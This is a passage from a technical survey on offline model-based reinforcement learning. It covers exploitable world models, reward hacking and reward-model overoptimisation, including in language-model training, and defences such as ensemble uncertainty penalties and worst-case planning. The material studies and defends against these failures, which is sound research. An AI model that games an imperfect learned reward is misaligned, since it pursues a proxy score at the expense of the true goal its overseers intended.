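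Choosing the best policy is harder than ordering most pairs correctly, because a larger pool gives more chances to pick a policy whose value the model overestimates. On the walking task, the normalised loss from choosing the model's top-ranked policy rose from 0.047 with 8 candidates to 0.083 with 32. On the running task, where the ranking was nearly perfect, the loss was very small and fell further with more candidates.

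### The safe horizon

Reversing the ranking of two policies matters little if their values are almost equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore counts a reversal only if both value functions separate the two policies by more than a tolerance $e$, in opposite directions. Such a reversal requires errors on the two policies that add up to more than $2e$, so it cannot occur if the estimate is wrong by at most $B\le e$ for every policy.

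The tight version of the simulation lemma supplies $B$. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is half of $\epsilon_T$, the world model's largest one-step error. If the reward is exact, setting $B=e$ and solving for the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives

$$H=\frac{(1+e)+\sqrt{(1-e)^2+4e/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the effective horizon is at most $H$, no set of policies has a reversal larger than $e$. For $e=1$ the formula for $H$ reduces to $1+1/\sqrt{\delta}$, which is 11 steps at $\delta=0.01$ and 101 steps at $\delta=0.0001$. The world model therefore has to be a hundred times as accurate for the agent to plan about ten times as far ahead.

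This square-root rule arises partly because the tolerance is fixed at one point, which is 9% of the largest possible value over 11 steps but only 1% over 101. If the tolerance is instead 10% of the largest possible value, the same bound gives about 12 and 1,112 steps.

The formula cannot be improved without further assumptions. The case that attains it resembles the one for the simulation lemma, except that the learned model mixes up a safe action with one that risks losing all later reward. Most errors do less harm than this, as four pairs of transition models on a three-state task show. The task has an effective horizon of 10, so no policy can be worth more than 10.

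| Relation between the two models | $\delta$ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

In the equivalent pair, one model mixes 70% of the other's transitions with 30% random transitions, so it is inaccurate but still ranks the policies in the same order. Of the two exploitable pairs, the one with the smaller $\delta$ has the far larger reversal. Prediction error alone is evidently a poor guide to how badly a world model misranks policies.

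The published safe horizon assumes that the reward is exact, but Lobel and Parr's bound also allows for a reward error of up to $\epsilon_R$. Setting the full bound equal to the tolerance $e$ should therefore give a safe horizon when both models are wrong. With $e=1$ and $\epsilon_R=0.05$, the safe horizon falls from 11 steps to 8.6 at $\delta=0.01$, and from 101 steps to 19 at $\delta=0.0001$. Even perfect dynamics would not raise it above 20 steps, because 20 reward errors of 0.05 add up to the whole tolerance. Even when an agent has a good simulator, an inaccurate reward model can limit how far ahead it can safely plan.

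### Whether training finds the reversal

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also note that their definition counts harmless reversals. For example, a robot that learns to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, but if such a policy exists and has a low learned reward and a high true one, the reward is hackable.

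When the gradients of the estimated and true values point in nearly the same direction, the steps that produce a reversal are almost perpendicular to both. Gradient training follows the estimate's gradient, and a small step along it also raises the true value as long as the two gradients are less than 90° apart. Beyond 90°, such a step lowers the true value, but the theorem doesn't predict whether training will reach a point where this happens.

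How often a search ends in a reversal therefore has to be measured. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested planners that look for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome is closest to a goal image. They executed the current plan after every round of the search. In 7 of 13 combinations of world model, task and search method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

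In Wall, one of the bad cases, the agent has to pass through a door. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted result kept improving. Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it on 82 problems from Wall and a cube-moving task. The failing plan had the better predicted score on all 82. Each of these fits the definition of a reversal, and an ordinary search found it. The same world model lost no problems on two other tasks, so the risk depends heavily on the task.

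Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for 500 further gradient steps against a fixed world model and found reversal rates of 30% and 20%. In one case the real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while the predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, however, the predicted returns fell too, so much of the damage came from training that failed to improve even the predicted return.

Even a reversal that training finds need not be harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a reward can be hackable whether the resulting policy is beneficial or detrimental, and they propose the value attained with no agent as the dividing line. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find Skalse and colleagues' standard for a safe reward too restrictive to be useful. They require only that the learned and true rewards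 correlate on the behaviour of some base policy, and they define reward hacking as optimisation that leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earned. Marklund and colleagues object that the base policy may already be good, so a policy that does worse is not always harmful, and that a single threshold cannot separate a slight loss from a severe one. For an offline learner, the policy that collected the data is still a natural choice of base, since training has not helped an agent that does worse than that policy.

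### Reward errors that do no harm

Some wrong rewards reverse the ranking of some pairs of policies and still improve training. Shang and colleagues study a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outputs and learns by policy gradient, which makes outputs more likely if their reward is above the current average. In the simplest version of their setting, each output's logit (the number the policy converts into a probability) grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. A common, mediocre output can therefore take probability from a rare, excellent one.

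In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts with a probability of 0.1 for the mediocre output and 0.001 for the best, the average reward is about −0.82, and the mediocre output's logit initially grows about 89 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon produces almost nothing but the mediocre output, and learning nearly stops there. If the learned reward wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved by this error grows without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks.

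By Skalse and colleagues' definition, this wrong reward is hackable. A policy that always gives the mediocre output is truly worth 0.8, and one that gives the best output half the time and a bad one otherwise is worth 0, yet the learned reward ranks them the other way round. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on training instead:

- **Harmful:** a bad output scores higher than the best one, or a common bad output scores above average, which can stall training even if the best output still ranks first.
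- **Harmless:** the wrong score is below the policy's starting average, so training generally moves away from the output anyway (unless it is the best one), or the policy almost never produces the output.
- **Helpful:** a mediocre output that is more common than the best one gets a low score.

Partial credit is a practical example. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. They also adjusted the usual accuracy test for reward models to ignore mistakes on answers that score below average. The adjusted test usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

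That analysis covers a single step with no learned dynamics, but a world model could move an error from one class to another. Whether a wrong score is harmless depends on the policy's average reward, which an agent trained on imagined rollouts estimates in the simulator. If the simulator underestimates how well the current policy performs, the estimated average drops, and a wrong score that would be below the average in the real environment can end up above it.

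## Uncertainty penalties and ensemble disagreement

A search can exploit a learned model only where the model's errors favour the policy, so a natural defence is to lower the score wherever the model is likely to be wrong. When there are few states, Jin and colleagues' algorithm can base this penalty on counts. But joint angles and camera images almost never repeat exactly, so engineers need another way to estimate a neural network's error.

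Engineers usually estimate uncertainty with an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights and often on different random samples of the data. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful because they all have to fit the same records. Where data are missing, their predictions can differ, and a wide spread suggests that the prediction is a guess.

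### Penalising the world model

Two groups published penalty methods for learned dynamics in May 2020. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, began with an exact expression for the error that wrong dynamics cause. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The learned model $\hat T$ and the real dynamics $T$ give different probabilities for the next state, and the resulting error in value is

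$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V(s')],$$

where $V(s')$ is the policy's true value from $s'$ onwards. Adding up $\gamma G$ over the policy's visits inside the world model, with the usual discounting, gives exactly the amount by which the world model overrates the policy.

Nobody can compute $G$, because $V$ and $T$ are unknown. But if no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, then $V$ cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $G$ is at most that number times the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. Let $u(s,a)$ be an estimate at least as large as this difference everywhere. The penalised reward is

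$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With this reward, no policy has a higher value in the world model than in reality, which is what the general argument for pessimism requires. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises the penalised value then satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-2\lambda\,U(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,$$

where $U(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of $u$ along the policy's imagined path. For the policy that collected the data, $U$ should be small, so the method should do at least about as well as that policy.

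The theoretical coefficient penalizes small errors heavily. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the next-state probabilities leads to a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward available in a step. Yu and colleagues therefore tuned $\lambda$ by hand in their experiments. They also replaced $u$ with an estimate that has no guarantee, the largest standard deviation that any network in their ensemble predicts.

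Yu and colleagues assume in their theory that the reward is known, although their networks predict it too. For unknown rewards, they suggest treating the reward as one more coordinate of the next state, so that a single $u$ bounds the errors in both. This suits data that include a reward with every transition. It doesn't help when the reward is learned from a separate set of preferences, because no record then contains both a next state and a reward.

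The experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of simulated control datasets. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. On data from the training history of a two-legged walker, the penalty raised the score from 22.2 to 39.0. On a mixture of expert and mediocre running data, it raised the score from 9.7 to 63.3. But on a similar mixture for a one-legged hopper, it lowered the score from 56.0 to 23.7, while simply imitating the data scored 111.9.

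A policy trained with an uncertainty penalty can still go beyond the recorded behaviour. Yu and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah to jump, using data recorded from running and a new reward for jumping. The policy averaged 4,017 points with the penalty and 2,971 without it, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, drew a hard boundary instead of subtracting a graded penalty. They trained four networks $f_1,\dots,f_4$ to predict the next state and measured disagreement as the largest distance between any two predictions:

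$$\mathrm{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert.$$

If the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold, the imagined rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, where the agent stays and receives a low reward at every step. Otherwise, the rollout continues and the reward is unchanged.

The cost of this caution depends on how soon a good policy leaves the known region. Let $\tau$ be the step at which it first does so in the real environment, and let rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. Apart from errors in the starting state and inside the known region, the method underrates the policy by at most

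$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\tau}\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$, values lie between −100 and 100. A policy can lose up to 73 points if it leaves the known region at step 100, but only about 1.3 if it leaves at step 500.

When Kidambi and colleagues trained policies in the world model without HALT, real performance at first matched that of earlier methods, but on three of four robots it could fall quickly after a few hundred updates. With HALT, learning was stable and the predicted value never rose much above the real value. The method still depended on good data. On the cheetah task, replacing data from a partly trained policy with the same amount from a random policy cut the return from 6,028 to 2,698.

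Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64.4 for their method over twelve D4RL datasets, against 36.6 for MOPO. The two methods also train the policy with different algorithms, so the gap in scores does not show that a hard boundary is better. A graded penalty has the advantage of letting the policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts both methods in one framework where engineers can combine them.

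### Penalising the reward model

Penalties on the reward matter most when few records have reward labels. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner with a small dataset that includes numerical rewards and a larger one without them. The larger dataset reduces uncertainty about the dynamics but not about the reward. If the learner fills in the missing rewards with ordinary predictions, some will be too high, and a pessimistic algorithm that takes them as given is no longer pessimistic.

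Their method, Provable Data Sharing, lowers the predicted rewards first. In the theoretical version, the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$, and regression on the labelled data gives estimated weights $\hat\theta$. The lowered reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=\max\Big\{\phi^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},\;0\Big\},\qquad \Lambda=\nu I+\sum_{\text{labelled}}\phi\phi^\top,$$

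where $\nu$ is a small constant and $\alpha$ sets the confidence level. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root is simply $1/\sqrt{n+\nu}$, where $n$ is the number of labels for that pair. The method then attaches these lowered rewards to all the data and runs Jin and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, which subtracts a second penalty based on both datasets.

Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the numbers of labelled and unlabelled records, and let $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each dataset covers the optimal policy, with higher values meaning better coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most of order

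$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}\;+\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}}.$$

More unlabelled data shrink the first term, which covers the dynamics, but not the second, which covers the reward. As in the simulation lemma, the dynamics term grows with the square of the effective horizon, while the reward term grows linearly. The reward term therefore becomes larger only when unlabelled records far outnumber labelled ones. With $\gamma=0.99$, ten features and equal coverage, the two terms are equal at a ratio of about 100,000 to 1.

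This bound also has no product of the two errors because, with high probability, the lowered reward is at most the true reward in every state. So even if the learner overestimates how often a policy reaches some state, it does not also overestimate the reward there.

Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound with the same two-part form for episodes of fixed length $H$ and a broader class of reward and value functions. In the simplest case, the reward part grows as $H$ and the dynamics part as $H^{5/2}$. One factor of $\sqrt H$ comes from their algorithm splitting the data into $H$ parts. Their result also requires data that cover all policies under consideration, not just the best one.

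For neural networks, Hu and colleagues train ten reward models, take the lowest prediction, subtract $k$ standard deviations and replace negative results with 0. They set $k$ automatically to 25 times the fraction by which the average predicted reward on the unlabelled data falls short of the average on the labelled data. A shortfall of 20% gives $k=5$, and no shortfall gives $k=0$.

They compared this with giving unlabelled data zero reward, using the plain predictions, and using the true rewards. The following D4RL results are for 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled steps.

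| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero reward | Plain prediction | Lowered prediction | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | Medium | 58.7 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 66.3 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

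Lowering the predicted rewards helped in all five cases, most clearly when expert data had labels and random data did not. But the lowered rewards also did better than the true rewards in every case, by more than 85 points in the last row, so the improvement can't come only from avoiding reward errors. On four robotic manipulation tasks, the average return was 119.1 with lowered predictions, 105.5 with unmodified predictions and 113.0 with true rewards.

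Language-model researchers developed similar penalties to counter overoptimisation, the pattern Gao and colleagues found in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested three ways to combine several reward models: their average, their lowest score, and their average minus a multiple of their variance. A larger model served as the true reward. With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 answers per prompt, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimisation. The average did lead to it when 25% of the preference labels were wrong. An average gives little protection because one model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average on its own.

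With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Ensembles evidently miss some errors that a stronger optimiser can find.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) makes the link to MOPO explicit. It treats preference data as a fixed offline dataset and the reward model as the imperfect model, so the policy is trained on the predicted reward minus its uncertainty. It cites 2023 work by Eisenstein and colleagues that also showed ensembles reduce overoptimisation, and notes that ensembles multiply the number of parameters and that their members may be too similar. Its own ensemble is a set of small trainable additions to a network.

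*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation further by putting three output layers on one shared network. It used a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model stood in for the true reward. The shared version reached about the same true reward as three separate models and needed one pass over the training data instead of three. However, three output layers on one network can disagree in fewer ways than three separate networks can.

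### Two penalties at once

An agent that trains on both learned models can subtract a penalty for each. In the practical version of their method, Pace and colleagues train one ensemble of reward models $\hat R_i$ and one of world models $\hat T_i$. They run the policy in the average world model $\hat T$ and maximise the total of

$$\hat R(s,a)-\big[\lambda_T\,u_T(s,a)+\lambda_R\,u_R(s,a)\big],$$

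where $\hat R$ is the average predicted reward. Each disagreement is the largest gap between two members:

$$u_R(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\big|\hat R_i(s,a)-\hat R_j(s,a)\big|,$$

$$u_T(s,a)=R_{\max}\,\max_{i,j}\sum_{s'}\big|\hat T_i(s'\mid s,a)-\hat T_j(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward of an episode. It converts a difference in probabilities into the reward that could be lost because of that difference.

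Pace and colleagues prove that this objective never overestimates a policy's true value, under conditions that replace the ensembles with *confidence sets*. A confidence set contains all the models that explain the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The true reward must lie in the reward set and the true dynamics in the dynamics set, each penalty must be the largest gap within its set, and both coefficients must be 1. Let $J_{T,R}$ be a policy's value under dynamics $T$ and reward $R$. The proof then has two steps:

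$$J_{\hat T,\;\hat R-u_R-u_T}\;\le\;J_{\hat T,\;R-u_T}\;\le\;J_{T,R}.$$

The first step holds because the true reward $R$ and the estimate $\hat R$ are both in the reward set. They differ by at most $u_R$, so $\hat R-u_R$ never exceeds $R$. The second step is MOPO's argument applied with the true reward. Pace and colleagues make each set wide enough to contain the truth with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, so both sets contain it with probability at least $1-\delta$.

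The interaction term does not need a third penalty. The first step compares the learned and true rewards on the visits that the *world model* predicts, which puts the interaction in the reward term, as in Timor and colleagues' split of the error. The penalty $u_R$ covers that term, so it must be large enough even in impossible states that no human ever labelled.

In the earlier example, the risky action has a true value of 0.45 and the safe one 0.6, but the two learned models together value the risky one at 0.75. Suppose the reward set contains scores of 0 and 1 for state X, and the dynamics set contains probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 for reaching it. The reward gap at X is 1, and the agent reaches X half the time in simulation, so the reward penalty averages 0.5. The probabilities of X and Y each differ by 0.4 across the dynamics set, so the dynamics penalty is 0.8.

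The penalised value is $0.75-0.5-0.8=-0.55$, so the agent correctly chooses the safe action. Either penalty alone would have been enough, and the estimate is negative even though no reward is, so adding the penalties may be more cautious than necessary.

### Errors that disagreement misses

The proof requires the truth to lie inside both sets, but an ensemble of a few networks may not contain it. If all the networks make the same mistake, the penalty is small where it should be large. Suppose every reward model in the example scores X between 0.98 and 1.02, and every world model gives it a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. The reward penalty is then 0.02 and the dynamics penalty 0.04, so the risky action keeps a value of 0.69 and the agent chooses it.

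The members are likely to share mistakes because they share data. Pace and colleagues train each network on a bootstrap sample, a set of records drawn at random with replacement that is the same size as the original dataset and contains, on average, about 63% of its distinct records. The members therefore treat rare records differently, but a situation missing from the dataset is missing from every sample. If the people who label trajectories consistently prefer something that merely looks good, every reward model learns that preference, and adding more members or more labels from the same people won't reveal the error.

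A penalty can also be large because an outcome is random, even when its average is well known. Suppose the data contain 10,000 trials of one action, whose outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The networks can predict its average outcome to within about 0.01. Another action always has the same outcome but appears only three times. The networks' predictions for it differ by 0.5, although each predicts a standard deviation of only 0.1. A penalty based on predicted standard deviation is ten times as large for the first action, while one based on disagreement is about fifty times as large for the second. The disagreement penalty is the right one here because a policy's value is an average, and well-measured randomness doesn't make an average uncertain.

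MOPO's practical penalty is the predicted standard deviation, which Yu and colleagues chose to capture both randomness and ignorance. Their benchmarks would hardly expose the problem with combining the two, because the simulated physics is deterministic, so a large predicted standard deviation there mostly means that the network fits poorly. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several penalties with the true prediction error during imagined rollouts. On one hopper dataset, the variance of the whole ensemble followed the true error most closely, and its square root behaved much like MOReL's measure.

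Preferences determine only differences in reward, so two ensemble members trained on them can agree on every comparison and still differ by a constant. If one member scores every state 3 points higher than another, the gap is 3 everywhere. If it instead scores one state only 2.5 points higher, the members disagree about that state's relative value, yet the penalty there is smaller. Engineers can avoid this by shifting each member's scores so that all members give the same average on a fixed set of reference trajectories.

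### Choosing the coefficients without real trials

The theory sets both coefficients to 1, which is appropriate only if the disagreements are the right size. But the size of an ensemble's disagreement is partly arbitrary, because the largest gap between two members' predictions grows with the number of members. For normally distributed predictions, this gap averages 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.1 with ten, so doubling the ensemble raises the penalty by about a third without any new information.

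The scale of disagreement also changes with the robot and the type of estimate. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model*, measured typical disagreement at a fixed point early in training. For two-step predictions by five output heads on a shared network, it was 0.081 for a four-legged robot called ANYmal-D and 0.133 for a simulated ant. When they instead randomly switched off parts of one network on ANYmal-D, it ranged from 0.083 to 0.385, depending on how many parts they switched off. A coefficient that works in one of these cases could be several times too large or too small in another.

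Zymla and colleagues also trained policies with several strengths $\lambda$ of a MOPO-style penalty on world-model disagreement. They measured how well the robot tracked its commands in imagined rollouts and in a conventional physics simulator. Without a penalty, the policy earned a higher imagined reward but visited states with more disagreement. As $\lambda$ rose, disagreement and imagined reward both fell, and the gap between imagined and simulated reward shrank.

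A smaller gap makes the imagined score more trustworthy, but it does not mean that the policy is better. A very strong penalty could close the gap by making the robot do little, so the simulated reward is the better guide for choosing the penalty's strength. The study did not test a real robot or a reward-model penalty. In a method with two penalties, a larger $\lambda_T$ could also close the gap by keeping the policy away from unfamiliar states, which can hide a value of $\lambda_R$ that is too small.

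Engineers normally choose a coefficient by testing the policy that each of several values produces. With two coefficients and five values for each, they would have to test 25 policies in the real environment, which an offline learner cannot do. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best penalty also depends on other settings, since much longer imagined rollouts usually improved results when combined with larger penalties.

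Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, tries to put disagreement on a common scale with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out data to find how large errors usually are. UNIQ has no world model and instead trains an ensemble that estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. It sets aside 20% of the data and computes, for each held-out transition,

$$\big|\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\big|,$$

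which would be small if the value estimates were consistent with what happened. It then takes a high quantile $\hat q$ of these mismatches and divides the ensemble's disagreement by it. Where the result is well above 1, the algorithm uses more cautious value estimates, and where it is well below 1, less cautious ones.

Removing the division by $\hat q$ cut the score on the hopper replay data from 59.3 to 16.1 and the average over four tasks from 59.4 to 45.2. These figures come from one training run per task, but the drop on the hopper data is large. UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the full set of nine tasks, with three runs each, compared with 81.6 for the method it builds on.

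UNIQ still needed tuning after calibration. It also subtracts $\kappa$ times the raw disagreement from its value targets, and it scored 58.1 on the hopper replay data with $\kappa=0$ but 13.7 with $\kappa=1$. Raising the number of ensemble members from three to five also cut the score on that dataset from 59.4 to 16.8. Upadhyay chose $\kappa$ separately for each task, though from held-out data rather than real trials.

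The statistical guarantee is narrower than a lower bound on value. If held-out and new transitions come from the same distribution, a new mismatch will be below $\hat q$ with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds on average over recorded behaviour and does not bound the disagreement in a particular state, which is why Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a scale factor. It also does not cover unfamiliar states to which optimisation may lead the policy.

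Engineers could calibrate a world model's penalty by choosing $\lambda_T$ so that the penalty exceeds the prediction error on, say, 95% of held-out transitions. Calibrating $\lambda_R$ is harder when the reward model is learned from preferences. A held-out comparison records which trajectory a person chose but not the true reward of either one, so engineers have no measured reward error to compare with the ensemble's disagreement. They can check whether trajectories with a predicted 73% chance of being preferred are chosen about 73% of the time, but only for pairs that people have compared.

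## Worst-case planning over both models

An uncertainty penalty subtracts a number to account for doubt about a model, but the right size for that number is hard to find offline. Worst-case planning avoids this problem by keeping every model that fits the data well, calculating what a policy would earn under each, and scoring the policy by the lowest result. When both the reward model and the world model are uncertain, the lowest result comes from the combination of reward function and transition probabilities that makes the policy look as bad as the data allow.

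### The FREEHAND algorithm

FREEHAND, an algorithm by Zhan and colleagues, plans for the worst pair. Its data are $N$ pairs of recorded trajectories, each with a label for the trajectory that a person preferred. The version for unknown dynamics has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to the labels and a world model to the transitions in all $2N$ trajectories, both by maximum likelihood.
2. Form a confidence set $\mathcal R$ of all candidate reward functions whose log-likelihood falls short of the best one's by at most a fixed allowance.
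3. Form a confidence set $\mathcal T$ of candidate dynamics in the same way.
4. Choose the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R'\in\mathcal R,\;T'\in\mathcal T}\Big\{J_{T',R'}(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[R'(\tau)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $J_{T',R'}(\pi)$ is the policy's value under dynamics $T'$ and reward $R'$, and $\mu$ is a reference distribution of trajectories, usually the recorded ones.

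An allowance of 5 keeps every model that makes the data at most $e^5\approx 148$ times less probable than the best-fitting model does. In theory, the allowance is proportional to $\log(M/\delta)$, where $M$ is the number of candidate models and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. For infinite classes such as neural networks, a measure of the class's complexity replaces $M$.

The reward may depend on the whole trajectory, as when a person judges a finished text, so the policy may depend on everything that has happened so far. The world model still only has to predict one step at a time. Uehara and Sun's earlier algorithm also plans for the worst dynamics in a confidence set, but it assumes the reward is known.

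A learner that can still collect data may use the same kind of sets to guide exploration rather than to avoid uncertainty. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) builds one confidence set for preferences and one for transitions, then plans optimistically so that the agent tries what it knows least about. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses offline data to build a confidence set of policies, then explores only within that set.

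### Why preferences need a reference

Without the subtracted term in step 4, FREEHAND could choose badly even with known dynamics, because preferences reveal only differences in reward. Suppose policy A reproduces the recorded behaviour and policy B is new. Two reward functions fit the labels about equally well:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Value under reward function 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Value under reward function 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
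| Lowest value | 0 | 0.3 |
| Lowest margin over A | 0 | −0.2 |

Ranking the policies by their lowest value favours B, although the data don't show whether B is better or worse than A. A ranks lower only because the first reward function gives it a low score overall, and comparisons between trajectories cannot determine that overall level. Measuring each policy against A under the same reward function removes the level from the ranking. On this measure, B could be 0.2 worse than the recorded behaviour, so the cautious choice is A.

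With the reference term included, a policy's score is its smallest improvement over the recorded behaviour under any pair of models in the sets. If the dynamics are known and the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour, because a policy that reproduces that behaviour scores 0. If the dynamics are learned, the chosen policy can be slightly worse, since the world model may mispredict even the recorded policy. The learner can estimate the reference term without a world model by averaging $R'$ over the recorded trajectories, which adds an error of order $1/\sqrt N$.

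### A bound with two terms

Zhan and colleagues prove that with high probability, for any comparison policy $\pi_c$,

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{\frac{c\log(M_R/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;H R_{\max}\,C_T\sqrt{\frac{c\log(HM_T/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The first term covers the error in the reward, and the second covers the error in the dynamics. $M_R$ and $M_T$ are the sizes of the two candidate classes, $H$ is the number of steps, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward of an episode, and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa$ depends on how preferences relate to rewards. The bound contains no product of the two errors, and quadrupling the number of pairs halves both terms.

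$C_R$ and $C_T$ measure coverage. For a candidate reward $R'$, let

$$\Delta(\tau,\tau')=\big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big]-\big[R'(\tau)-R'(\tau')\big]$$

be its error about the difference between two trajectories. Then

$$C_R=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{R'}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_c,\;\tau'\sim\mu}\big[\Delta(\tau,\tau')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded pairs}}\big[\Delta(\tau,\tau')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

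The coefficient is large if some candidate reward predicts the recorded comparisons well but misestimates how much better $\pi_c$ is than the reference. $C_T$ is the corresponding ratio for candidate dynamics along the comparison policy's path.

Both terms contain the same $N$ because FREEHAND trains both models on the labelled pairs. But the proof handles the two sets separately, so the world model could also learn from unlabelled trajectories, and adding more of them would shrink the second term. It would not shrink the first term, as in Hu and colleagues' bound for numerical rewards. Pace and colleagues use separate datasets for the two models and also obtain a bound with a transition term and a reward term.

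### Where the interaction term goes

Let $m(\pi)$ be a policy's true margin over the reference, and let $L(\pi)$ be its lowest margin over the two sets. With high probability the sets contain the true reward $R$ and the true dynamics $T$, so $L(\pi)\le m(\pi)$ for every policy. The general argument for pessimism then gives

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi)=m(\pi_c)-m(\hat\pi)\;\le\;m(\pi_c)-L(\pi_c).$$

Only the comparison policy remains. Let $(T^\circ,R^\circ)$ be the worst pair for it. Adding and subtracting its value under the true dynamics and the reward $R^\circ$ splits the remaining error in two:

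$$\Big\{\big[J_{T,R}(\pi_c)-\mathbb{E}_\mu R\big]-\big[J_{T,R^\circ}(\pi_c)-\mathbb{E}_\mu R^\circ\big]\Big\}+\Big\{J_{T,R^\circ}(\pi_c)-J_{T^\circ,R^\circ}(\pi_c)\Big\}.$$

The first part is the reward error on the policy's real path. $R^\circ$ fits the labels well, so its error on the recorded pairs is small, and $C_R$ converts that error into one for the comparison policy. The second part is the dynamics error, but with $R^\circ$ as the reward. When rewards add up over steps, and $d$ and $d^\circ$ are the visit distributions under $T$ and $T^\circ$, the second part equals

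$$\sum (d-d^\circ)\,R\;+\;\sum (d-d^\circ)(R^\circ-R).$$

The last sum is the interaction term. It belongs to the dynamics part here, as in Talvitie's division of the error, but to the reward part in the proof for summed penalties.

Zhan and colleagues bound the dynamics part by replacing the true transition probabilities with those of $T^\circ$ one step at a time. Each replacement can change the value by at most $R_{\max}$ times the expected total absolute difference in next-state probabilities at that step. With $H$ steps, this gives the factor $HR_{\max}$.

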